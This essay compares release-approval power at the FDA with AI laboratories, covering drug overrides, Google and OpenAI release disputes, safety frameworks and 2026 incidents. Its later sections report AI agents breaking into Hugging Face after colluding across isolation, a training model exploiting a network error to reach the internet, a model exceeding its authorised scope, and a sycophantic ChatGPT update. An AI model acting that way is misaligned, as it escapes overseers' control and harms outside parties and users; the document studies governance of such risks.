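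The law gave Woodcock some support. Congress had told the FDA in 2012 to use flexible approaches to accelerated approval, though it said the standards of evidence had not changed. Accelerated approval is bound to let through some drugs that fail later, and Woodcock said it should not be limited to "sure bet" drugs. Duchenne specialists writing from UCLA (2016) agreed that the evidence for eteplirsen was sufficient. Marks also argued for flexibility with rare diseases, where large trials are often impossible, as RAPS reported in 2023.

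For a fatal disease with no treatment, the release threshold should be high. Eteplirsen also seemed fairly safe, so a mistaken approval would do less harm. But Unger listed other harms. Boys would need weekly infusions, many through permanent catheters that can cause serious infections. Some might give up steroids, which do help. Once eteplirsen was on sale, few patients would stop taking it to join a trial of something better.

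Unger also proposed letting patients have eteplirsen at cost while the company tested higher doses, which would have answered much of the argument about patients without alternatives. In response, Woodcock told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and would not be able to keep studying the drug without approval. If she was right, refusing approval might have ended the research as well as delayed the drug. But a regulator who accepts this argument will be more lenient with companies that are short of cash, regardless of their data. According to BioPharma Dive, Califf concluded that she had not given in to outside pressure.

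### Does the record free reviewers to say no?

The formula for the release threshold can be extended to include overrides. Let v be the probability that a leader overrules a refusal, and suppose that the leader then takes all the blame. Let c be the trouble a reviewer expects from disagreeing with the leader. Recommending release still carries an expected blame of p × a, while recommending refusal now costs (1 − v) × (1 − p) × d + c. The reviewer recommends release when

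p ≤ ((1 − v)d + c) / (a + (1 − v)d).

The invented reviewer from the opening section expects 9 units of blame for a harmful release and 1 for a wrongful delay, and so has a threshold of 10 percent. If leaders overrule half of all refusals and there is no penalty for disagreeing, the threshold falls to 0.5 / 9.5, or about 5 percent. The reviewer expects less blame for refusing, because half the time somebody else will release the product and answer for it. If disagreeing brings a penalty of 2 units, the threshold rises to 2.5 / 9.5, or about 26 percent, and the reviewer approves products that they would otherwise have rejected.

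The low threshold also gives leaders more reason to overrule reviewers, because a leader learns little from a refusal by someone who refuses nearly everything. This may partly explain Woodcock's impatience with her staff.

At least for eteplirsen and Elevidys, the blame fell mostly on the official who signed the approval. This evidence comes largely from Public Citizen, which has long worried more about bad approvals than about delays. The record also did not help reviewers while the decision was pending, when patients and members of Congress were pressing them to support approval.

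FDA reviewers seem to have felt free to recommend refusal. The Elevidys teams did so in 2024 although Marks had overruled them the year before. Unger kept his post and went on criticising the eteplirsen decision in public, as Pink Sheet's *FDA's Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent* describes. But the eteplirsen team stopped trying to persuade Woodcock, and most of them offered no comments on her draft decision. One reviewer, who spoke to the board anonymously, knew the literature Woodcock cited very well but saw no point in responding. A leader can therefore have every objection on paper and still miss the best argument against the decision. The reviewer also said that at least two colleagues had left or were leaving after the dispute and the outside pressure.

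These cases also include only reviewers who objected. A reviewer who expected to be overruled and recommended approval instead would look in the file like one who agreed. Unlike Boeing's representatives, FDA reviewers don't work for the company whose product they review, so they probably expect less trouble for saying no than a reviewer on the developer's payroll would.

### How common overrides are

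We can't tell from three famous drugs how often leaders overrule reviewers, or how often they are right to. Unger thought eteplirsen might be the first drug for which a centre director had overruled both the review team and an advisory committee on whether it worked. KFF Health News' *Despite Staff Opposition, FDA Official OKs Sarepta's Duchenne Gene Therapy* cites a count by the news site STAT, in which the 2024 Elevidys decision was the third time a top official had overruled staff in Sarepta's favour. So at least three of the best-known overrides involve one company and one disease, and the patients' families are unusually well organised.

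Disagreement at lower levels of the agency is probably much more common. In 1998, FDA physicians told Public Citizen that they had opposed 27 drugs the agency approved. A fair estimate would need every application on which the reviewers and the signing official disagreed, including those the FDA refused. Leaving out the refusals would make leaders look more permissive than they are.

### The voucher programme

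A leader who overrules reviewers puts their own name on the approval, and in 2025 some leaders did not want to do that. In June 2025 the commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which speeds up review for products that serve national priorities, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. The programme promised approval in as little as one month, compared with six to ten months for a normal review.

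*FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) draws mostly on anonymous staff accounts to describe how the agency approved these drugs. Senior leaders voted on each approval, and the reviewers had no vote. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, declined to sign off because he had doubts about the programme's legality. He resigned in November 2025 over an unrelated matter. Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, was next in line and also declined after looking further into the legal implications. The task of signing off then went to Mallika Mundkur, the deputy chief medical officer.

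Tidmarsh and Brenner were senior leaders, not career reviewers. Career staff objected to the process. Reviewers of Eli Lilly's obesity pill said data on its chemistry seemed to be missing, and a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. They could not refuse to sign, because neither they nor their supervisors had the authority to sign any longer.

An official who signs an approval can face investigations or lawsuits if the drug later proves harmful. The two leaders reportedly worried about the programme's legality, not about a particular drug. Their case shows that a leader can want faster approvals and still avoid being the person responsible for one, but it doesn't show that fear of a harmful release stops leaders from signing. Dan Troy, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the commissioner had broad legal discretion over who handles reviews.

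The programme also raised suspicions about motives. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, found that companies with White House deals on drug prices marketed 10 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. Woodcock, who had overruled her own staff on eteplirsen, said that vouchers penalised reviewers by making them rush (Bloomberg Law, *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*). But some of the drugs were good, including a combination for multiple myeloma that had cut deaths by 54 percent in a large trial (BioSpace, *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*, 2026). The agency delayed two other voucher drugs, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death.

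Makary resigned in May 2026. By November the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, five of them after he left, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. The agency had awarded no new vouchers since his departure. The leaders' council had stopped operating and did not vet the two latest approvals. The FDA says work under the programme continues and career staff are evaluating the applications.

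Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency also seems to have stopped publishing its refusal letters. The letters gave outsiders a rare view of the drugs the FDA turns down. Without them, the public will again see mainly the disputes that ended in approval.

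## 2019 to 2025: Release disputes at Google and OpenAI

AI companies, unlike the FDA, mostly choose what to disclose about a release, and outsiders have learned of most objections from leaks, departing staff or court testimony. Five disputes at Google and OpenAI became public between 2019 and 2025. In one, critics accused OpenAI of too much caution. In the others, a product went out despite doubts, after a hurried review or with no review. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini and OpenAI has rewritten its safety rules, so the four disputes before 2025 are a poor guide to how either company reviews models today.

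### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in the same style. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

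Many researchers thought this was excessive caution, and some called it a publicity stunt. They could not check claims about the model because they did not have it. In August, two young computer scientists published their own copy, three months before OpenAI released the original.

The lack of misuse doesn't prove that the wait was a mistake, because OpenAI released the smaller versions first partly to find out whether people would misuse them. OpenAI also could not take the model back once others had downloaded it. Under Carpenter's model of drug approval, there is good reason to wait for more evidence when a decision is hard to undo.

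There is no sign that a safety reviewer fought OpenAI's management over GPT-2. The company chose to delay the release, and it was criticized because it announced the delay. A company that withholds a model without announcing it avoids this criticism.

### Bard

Google had worked on chatbots well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not released one to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents, the company had been wary of its power and of the ethical questions. Even its engineers sometimes had trouble getting access to its most advanced models.

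After ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Product and engineering staff tended to blame the company's public commitment to ethics for the delay, and part of that blame fell on the people who did the reviews.

In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and she suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough for fairness, though child safety still required 100 percent. Employees who then tested Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and that its scuba diving advice could kill. In February 2023 one of them asked the company not to launch Bard, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

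In March, two reviewers under Gennai formally recommended blocking Bard's release in their risk evaluation, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Business Insider. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

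These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since she could have both added risks and removed the recommendation. If she did remove it, the leaders who made the decision may never have known that the reviewers had said no. When Janet Woodcock overruled the eteplirsen reviewers at the FDA, their recommendation stayed on file.

Press reports named Gennai and blamed Google's leaders, and they left the two reviewers anonymous. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

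The leaders may still have been right to launch. Some employees believed Bard was safer than its competitors, and a reporter whose review appeared in Fortune (2023) found it tamer than Microsoft's chatbot and free of the disturbing behaviour others had shown. Much of the internal criticism was about wrong answers, which are less serious when users expect them. But the reviewers had objected that Bard could cause harm, and one reporter's pleasant conversation with it is not enough to rule that out.

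Two changes that winter would have made anyone at Google who expected to share the blame more willing to release a product. The code red increased the blame for a delay. According to employees, Google's leaders also thought the public might forgive the faults of products labeled "experiments", which would reduce the blame for a harmful release. *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023), the company's own explanation of the product, still called it an early experiment in October 2023.

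The Bard reviewers could only give advice, so they worked under neither an approval rule nor a veto rule. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary outside research papers, the cloud business and a few sensitive topics. Bloomberg's sources said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI products. One former employee said that asking to work on fairness had hurt their performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, said that people in her position were "literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". Many of these people had lost arguments or left the company, and some may remember the period more harshly than colleagues who stayed. But the two reviewers did object, so the Bard case is better evidence that managers set advice aside than that reviewers were afraid to give it.

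### The Bing test in India

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint safety board to approve new releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India without the board's approval.

Microsoft first told the newspaper that its tests in India had not used any OpenAI models. It then confirmed that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

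Some users in India had bad experiences with the chatbot. Semafor found a post on a Microsoft forum from a user the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative answering questions there did not seem to know what they were talking about. GPT-4 supplied only some of the answers in the test Microsoft described, so the abusive answers may have come from another model.

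Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and the chatbot soon behaved in the same way towards American reporters. Fortune (2023) quoted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, as saying that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right about the lab, but users in India had already discovered them. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Digital Trends summarises, OpenAI had also warned Microsoft before the launch. After the launch Microsoft limited how many replies a user could get in one session, then slowly relaxed the limit.

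On paper, the joint board had an approval rule, so the test should have waited for its approval. But an approval rule works only if the people who can release the product ask and then wait for an answer. Selling a drug without the FDA's approval is illegal, whereas Microsoft risked at most a dispute with its partner by testing without the board's approval.

OpenAI's directors were poorly informed about the company's safety processes and releases. On The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Helen Toner, a former director, said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the board had voiced extreme concern about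 this, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, said under oath that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

These witnesses had their own conflicts with Altman. Toner had voted to dismiss him in November 2023, and Murati now runs another AI company. Murati and Zilis gave evidence in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, and the jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit, so the verdict is weak evidence on whether Altman misled anyone over safety reviews.

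### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 under a framework it had adopted the previous December (OpenAI 2023). The framework allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for catastrophic risk after safeguards. The tests covered cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. A Safety Advisory Group of employees advised the company's leaders, who made the decision.

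That July the *Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had about a week for these tests and felt pressure to rush them to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. The company replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. According to a version of the article in the Sun Journal, its representative also said that top executives fully supported the team running the tests.

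OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium", so the release complied with the framework, and no reviewer is known to have advised against it. But a passing score is less reassuring when the test is short. As an invented example, suppose one model in ten is above the limit. If a full test catches 90 percent of such models, a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being above the limit. If a rushed test catches only half, the chance is about 5 percent. The limit and the score are the same in both cases, and the reviewer can approve the release without overlooking anything in the results.

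GPT-4o did not cause a known catastrophe of the kind these tests looked for, and the public blame fell on OpenAI's leaders. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By April 2025, according to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI had disbanded his team and reassigned two successive heads of preparedness, the team that tests for catastrophic risks. A former senior employee told the newsletter that the first had been the only person in a safety role with any power. The *Financial Times* had just reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. A company spokesperson said its safety practices were still very rigorous and called the description unfair.

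Most of the outside testers Sherwood News interviewed thought that OpenAI took safety seriously and found its process robust. They had no part in setting the launch date, so they may have seen little of the pressure on employees. Testers can also work carefully and still have too little time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best documented of the five disputes concerns an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

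OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making highly scored answers more likely. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new score and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, the update went through several kinds of review:

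- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality
- safety tests, which could block a launch and mostly covered direct harm by malicious users
- conversations with expert testers, which staff called "vibe checks"
- a trial with a small share of users

The update did well in automated tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

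The trial data deserved less weight than OpenAI gave them, because users enjoy being flattered. Suppose an update has a 20 percent chance of being too flattering, and users like 90 percent of flattering updates and 60 percent of good ones. If users like the update in a trial, the chance that it is too flattering rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 percent. On these invented numbers, the result that reassured OpenAI should have made it slightly more worried. The developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and trial over the testers.

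OpenAI could also undo this release, which it could not have done with GPT-2. It completed the launch on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Being able to withdraw a product quickly justifies releasing it at a higher probability of harm. If withdrawal cuts the loss from a harmful release from 3 units to 1, while the loss from a wrongful delay stays at 1, the highest acceptable probability of harm rises from 25 to 50 percent. But withdrawing the model could not help someone who had already acted on its advice. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement on the matter, about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so the model reached a great many users in just a few days.

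OpenAI took the blame as a company and did not name anyone who had made the decision. It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user data looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before every launch. On paper, this replaced testers' advice with an approval rule, but OpenAI did not say who would give the approval or whether an uneasy tester could withhold it.

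### Disputes that stay private

Bard and the April 2025 update are the only cases in which managers clearly went ahead despite doubts from reviewers or testers. Nobody consulted the reviewers in time for the Bing test, and the GPT-4o reviewers had too few days. None of the cases clearly shows deference by reviewers, but deference would leave little trace, and Google employees told Bloomberg that speaking up had come to seem futile.

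Public blame did not fall on an individual reviewer in any of the five disputes. Most of it fell on chief executives, managers such as Gennai, or the company. Reviewers at AI companies who noticed this would expect little public blame for a harmful release, but they would still expect trouble from the people they worked with every day if they opposed a launch.

The public record probably overstates how often managers reject objections, because employees who lose an argument over safety usually have more reason to call a reporter than those who win. If reporters learned of half the disputes that ended in a release but only one in twenty of those that ended in a delay, four known releases and one known delay would imply about eight releases and 20 delays in total. These rates are invented, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 is known only because the company announced it, so the calculation just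 illustrates how misleading the public count could be.

Some long delays drew little public argument. Google held back its chatbots until a competitor released one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023 after months of safety work, though the test in India happened during that period. Neither delay shows that a reviewer won a dispute, because a company may also wait for commercial or technical reasons.

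Legal duties hide disputes over launches that reviewers stopped as well as launches that managers forced through. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner said that confidentiality duties still bound her as a former director, and that she had to be careful because lawyers could compare her statements for small discrepancies. Some employees who left OpenAI had signed agreements not to criticise the company, which it later cancelled.

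## October 2025 to December 2026: Written powers to stop an AI release, and their use

In October 2025 OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to serve a stated public mission as well as its shareholders. The non-profit that controls it is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. They agreed not to object after OpenAI made commitments about its Safety and Security Committee, a group of the non-profit's directors. The committee's power over OpenAI's models was now set out in a public document that the company had signed with a state government. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

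### Advice and decisions inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the company's most capable models and deals with risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a release, staff test the model and report on its dangerous capabilities. If those capabilities are high enough, staff also report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, then decides.

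The group works under neither an approval rule nor a veto rule. Management can decide without it, and OpenAI said that the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't hold up a release by failing to answer. If the group objects, it can only try to persuade the chief executive, whereas Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market by sending a letter every 60 days.

Management also appoints the group's members and chair, for one-year terms that it may renew, so anyone who recommends against a release is opposing the people who decide whether they stay in the group. The framework also tells the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes it harder to recommend against a release outright. But OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. After a disaster, a member who had objected would have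 evidence of it, just as the FDA reviewers who opposed approving eteplirsen had a record of their objections.

### Two descriptions of the committee's power

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) describes the Safety and Security Committee's power in two ways. In paragraph 9, OpenAI promises a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In paragraph 11, the committee can demand safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

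If the committee has not finished its discussion by the launch date, the launch has to wait under paragraph 9 but goes ahead under paragraph 11.

Paragraph 9 may give the committee less power than it seems to. The approval right covers matters "as described above", and the text above says the committee oversees safety "processes and practices". The committee might therefore approve the company's testing procedures and leave each release to management. It would then have an approval rule for procedures and a veto rule for releases. The word "effective" could also mean that management makes the formal decision but in practice does not go ahead without the committee's agreement.

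Other documents are closer to paragraph 11. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the power to halt releases among OpenAI's commitments and mentions no approval right. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can see how decisions are made, review them and ask for reports, and the board as a whole may reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides. It also bars the release of a model when the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but the chief executive decides whether to accept that risk.

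According to the California memorandum, the approval right was "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. Under the Preparedness Framework, which had been in force for six months by then, the chief executive made the final decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate if the chief executive decides first and the committee then has to agree, or if the committee approves only procedures. The contract would settle the question, and the memorandum obliges OpenAI to send it to the attorney general.

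Whether a committee must approve a release or can only halt it matters a lot to its members. If they approve a model that does serious harm, any investigation will examine their decision alongside the chief executive's. If they could only halt the release and did not, omission bias would probably soften the blame.

The memorandum makes it harder for the committee to avoid blame by staying silent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives everything the directors receive, plus any further information on safety, so he could not easily claim that nobody had told him about a danger. The committee also could not defend itself by saying that a model had passed its tests, because it may halt a model that has passed. On safety matters, the members may consider only OpenAI's mission, so they can't cite the cost to shareholders either.

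The power to halt a model that is within the limits would still be hard to use. At NASA, the objections that stopped launches tended to rest on something anyone could check, such as wind speed. A committee that halts a model after it has passed every test can cite only its own judgment. Some members may also be directors of the company that wants the release. The memorandum requires the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, and one other director of the non-profit to do the same within a year. It also requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards.

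### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, requires a formal decision on each Risk Report, which covers all the company's models and is published every three to six months. Staff draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. Afterwards they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

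The officer's duties include approving decisions on development and release, so the officer has an approval power. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer refuses and the chief executive wants to go ahead. Like Boeing's authorised representatives, the officer works for the company that wants to release the product.

The board and the trust must approve the report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Taking the decision away from management makes sense because a company in a race can nearly always make this argument. But the chief executive and the officer will usually be the first to judge how large a role the argument played. If they conclude that the models are safe enough regardless of competitors, they don't need anyone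 else's approval. They could reach that conclusion sincerely, like the Indian loan officers on permissive pay schemes.

Anthropic firmly commits to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will very soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. It will then match those measures before going ahead. The 2024 version of the policy was stricter, because Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but an officer who wants a delay will now seldom have a rule that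 requires one, and will have to win the argument on the merits.

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must also discuss whether the company's internal use of certain new models still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. The policy requires no such review of models the company held back. An officer who considers this will expect more scrutiny of a harmful decision to go ahead than of a wrongful delay. Critics of the FDA complain about the same asymmetry.

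Other parts of the policy should make objecting less risky. At least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. In some cases outside experts must also review the report, and the trust can ask for an outside review at any time. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms. But they normally receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, so their criticism may embarrass management but cannot block its decision.

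Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an approval rule in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Once a model reached a critical capability level, Google could make it generally available only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The bodies Google named were its own internal councils, so the reviewers answered to the company. Google has since revised the framework.

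| Step | Who acts | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: recommendation on a release | Safety Advisory Group | Advice |
| OpenAI: final decision on a release | Chief executive or delegate | Management's own decision |
| OpenAI: reversing that decision | Board | Veto |
| OpenAI: paragraph 9 | Safety and Security Committee | Approval, perhaps only of procedures |
| OpenAI: paragraph 11 | Safety and Security Committee | Veto |
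| Anthropic: Risk Report and the plans based on it | Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Approval |
| Anthropic: Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' risks | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approval |
| Anthropic: outside review | Independent experts | Advice, usually after the decision |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: general release at a critical capability level | Internal governance body | Approval |

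### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

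The agents did this before anyone had to decide on a release, so no reviewer could have prevented the breach by refusing one. OpenAI's written rules mostly covered release. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards against severe harm throughout development only for models at the framework's highest capability level.

The committee's share of the blame again depends on which description of its power is right. Paragraph 9 covers the development of models as well as their release. If the committee had to approve the company's safety practices during development, it shares responsibility for the practices that let the agents out. If it could only demand safeguards or halt a release, it merely failed to intervene in a test it may never have heard of.

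In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but they fit the pattern of earlier disputes at AI companies, in which public blame fell on the company or its leaders and never on an individual reviewer. Bonta's office had accepted the committee's powers as a safeguard about a year earlier.

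### Two training pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI paused training twice in three months. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) for two weeks on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model in training used an error in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's account. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

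During this pause, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was acting on test results for an unreleased product, which is how a safety review is supposed to work. But it was also a week after the second incident, when management had good reason to fear another.

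There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee ordered any of these three decisions. OpenAI presented the pauses as its own choices, and under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive would have made them. Management probably made the decisions itself, though the committee or the advisory group may have pressed for them in private. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential, so people outside the company cannot rule out that it had a part.

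The confidentiality also affects blame. Committee members get no credit for secretly stopping a dangerous model, but the public would learn of a harmful release they had allowed. FDA reviewers saw Kelsey receive an award for her caution, but members of OpenAI's committee have not seen a colleague honoured in this way.

OpenAI said the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The company added that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

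Both of OpenAI's pauses came after a problem had become public or was about to. The FDA reacted similarly to the death in the University of Pennsylvania gene therapy trial. The pauses suggest that management can be cautious without a reviewer forcing it to, at least while it expects heavy blame for the next accident. They are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an internal warning in a year without public incidents, when a delay would cost the company as much and nobody outside would be watching.

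### Safety reviews before training continues

The breach and the September incident both happened during testing or training, and OpenAI responded by extending its reviews to those stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company hoped that this documentation would eventually amount to full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, but admitted that making them as rigorous for AI would be difficult.

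On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's controls for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI mainly relies on containing the model, and it no longer connects the environments where it trains frontier models to the live internet. During internal use, employees may give a model access to the internet, the company's code and its messaging system, so OpenAI relies more on testing and monitoring the model's behaviour. On public release, it must also guard against misuse by outsiders. According to IT之家's summary of the post, OpenAI wants stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases.

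The Insider reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification. This approval rule applies much earlier than the old ones did. It also puts the burden of proof on the researchers who want to run the task, whereas at Thiokol the burden fell on the people who wanted to stop the launch.

How much the change achieves depends on who approves the justifications. If a manager who needs the results approves them, the rule may produce more paperwork than caution. If a separate safety team does, it will face far more decisions than the few big releases a year that the advisory group was set up to judge, and it may have as little time for each one as Kelsey's branch had for new drug trials in the 1970s.

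Around the start of December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a version of this rule for the whole industry. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each agreed level of capability. InfoCom notes that they did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. Without an outside judge, each company would decide for itself whether its safeguards were adequate.

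### The White House accord and outside assessors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

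A board committee and an auditor do not by themselves create an approval rule or a veto rule. An auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work, usually after the fact, and a committee may only receive reports. Both could still change who gets blamed. Directors who sit on a safety committee have a duty to pay attention, which makes their silence harder to excuse. An auditor's written warning would also make it hard for management to claim later that it had not known.

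OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its first outside assessors on 16 November. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

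In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell the company before discussing anything of substance.

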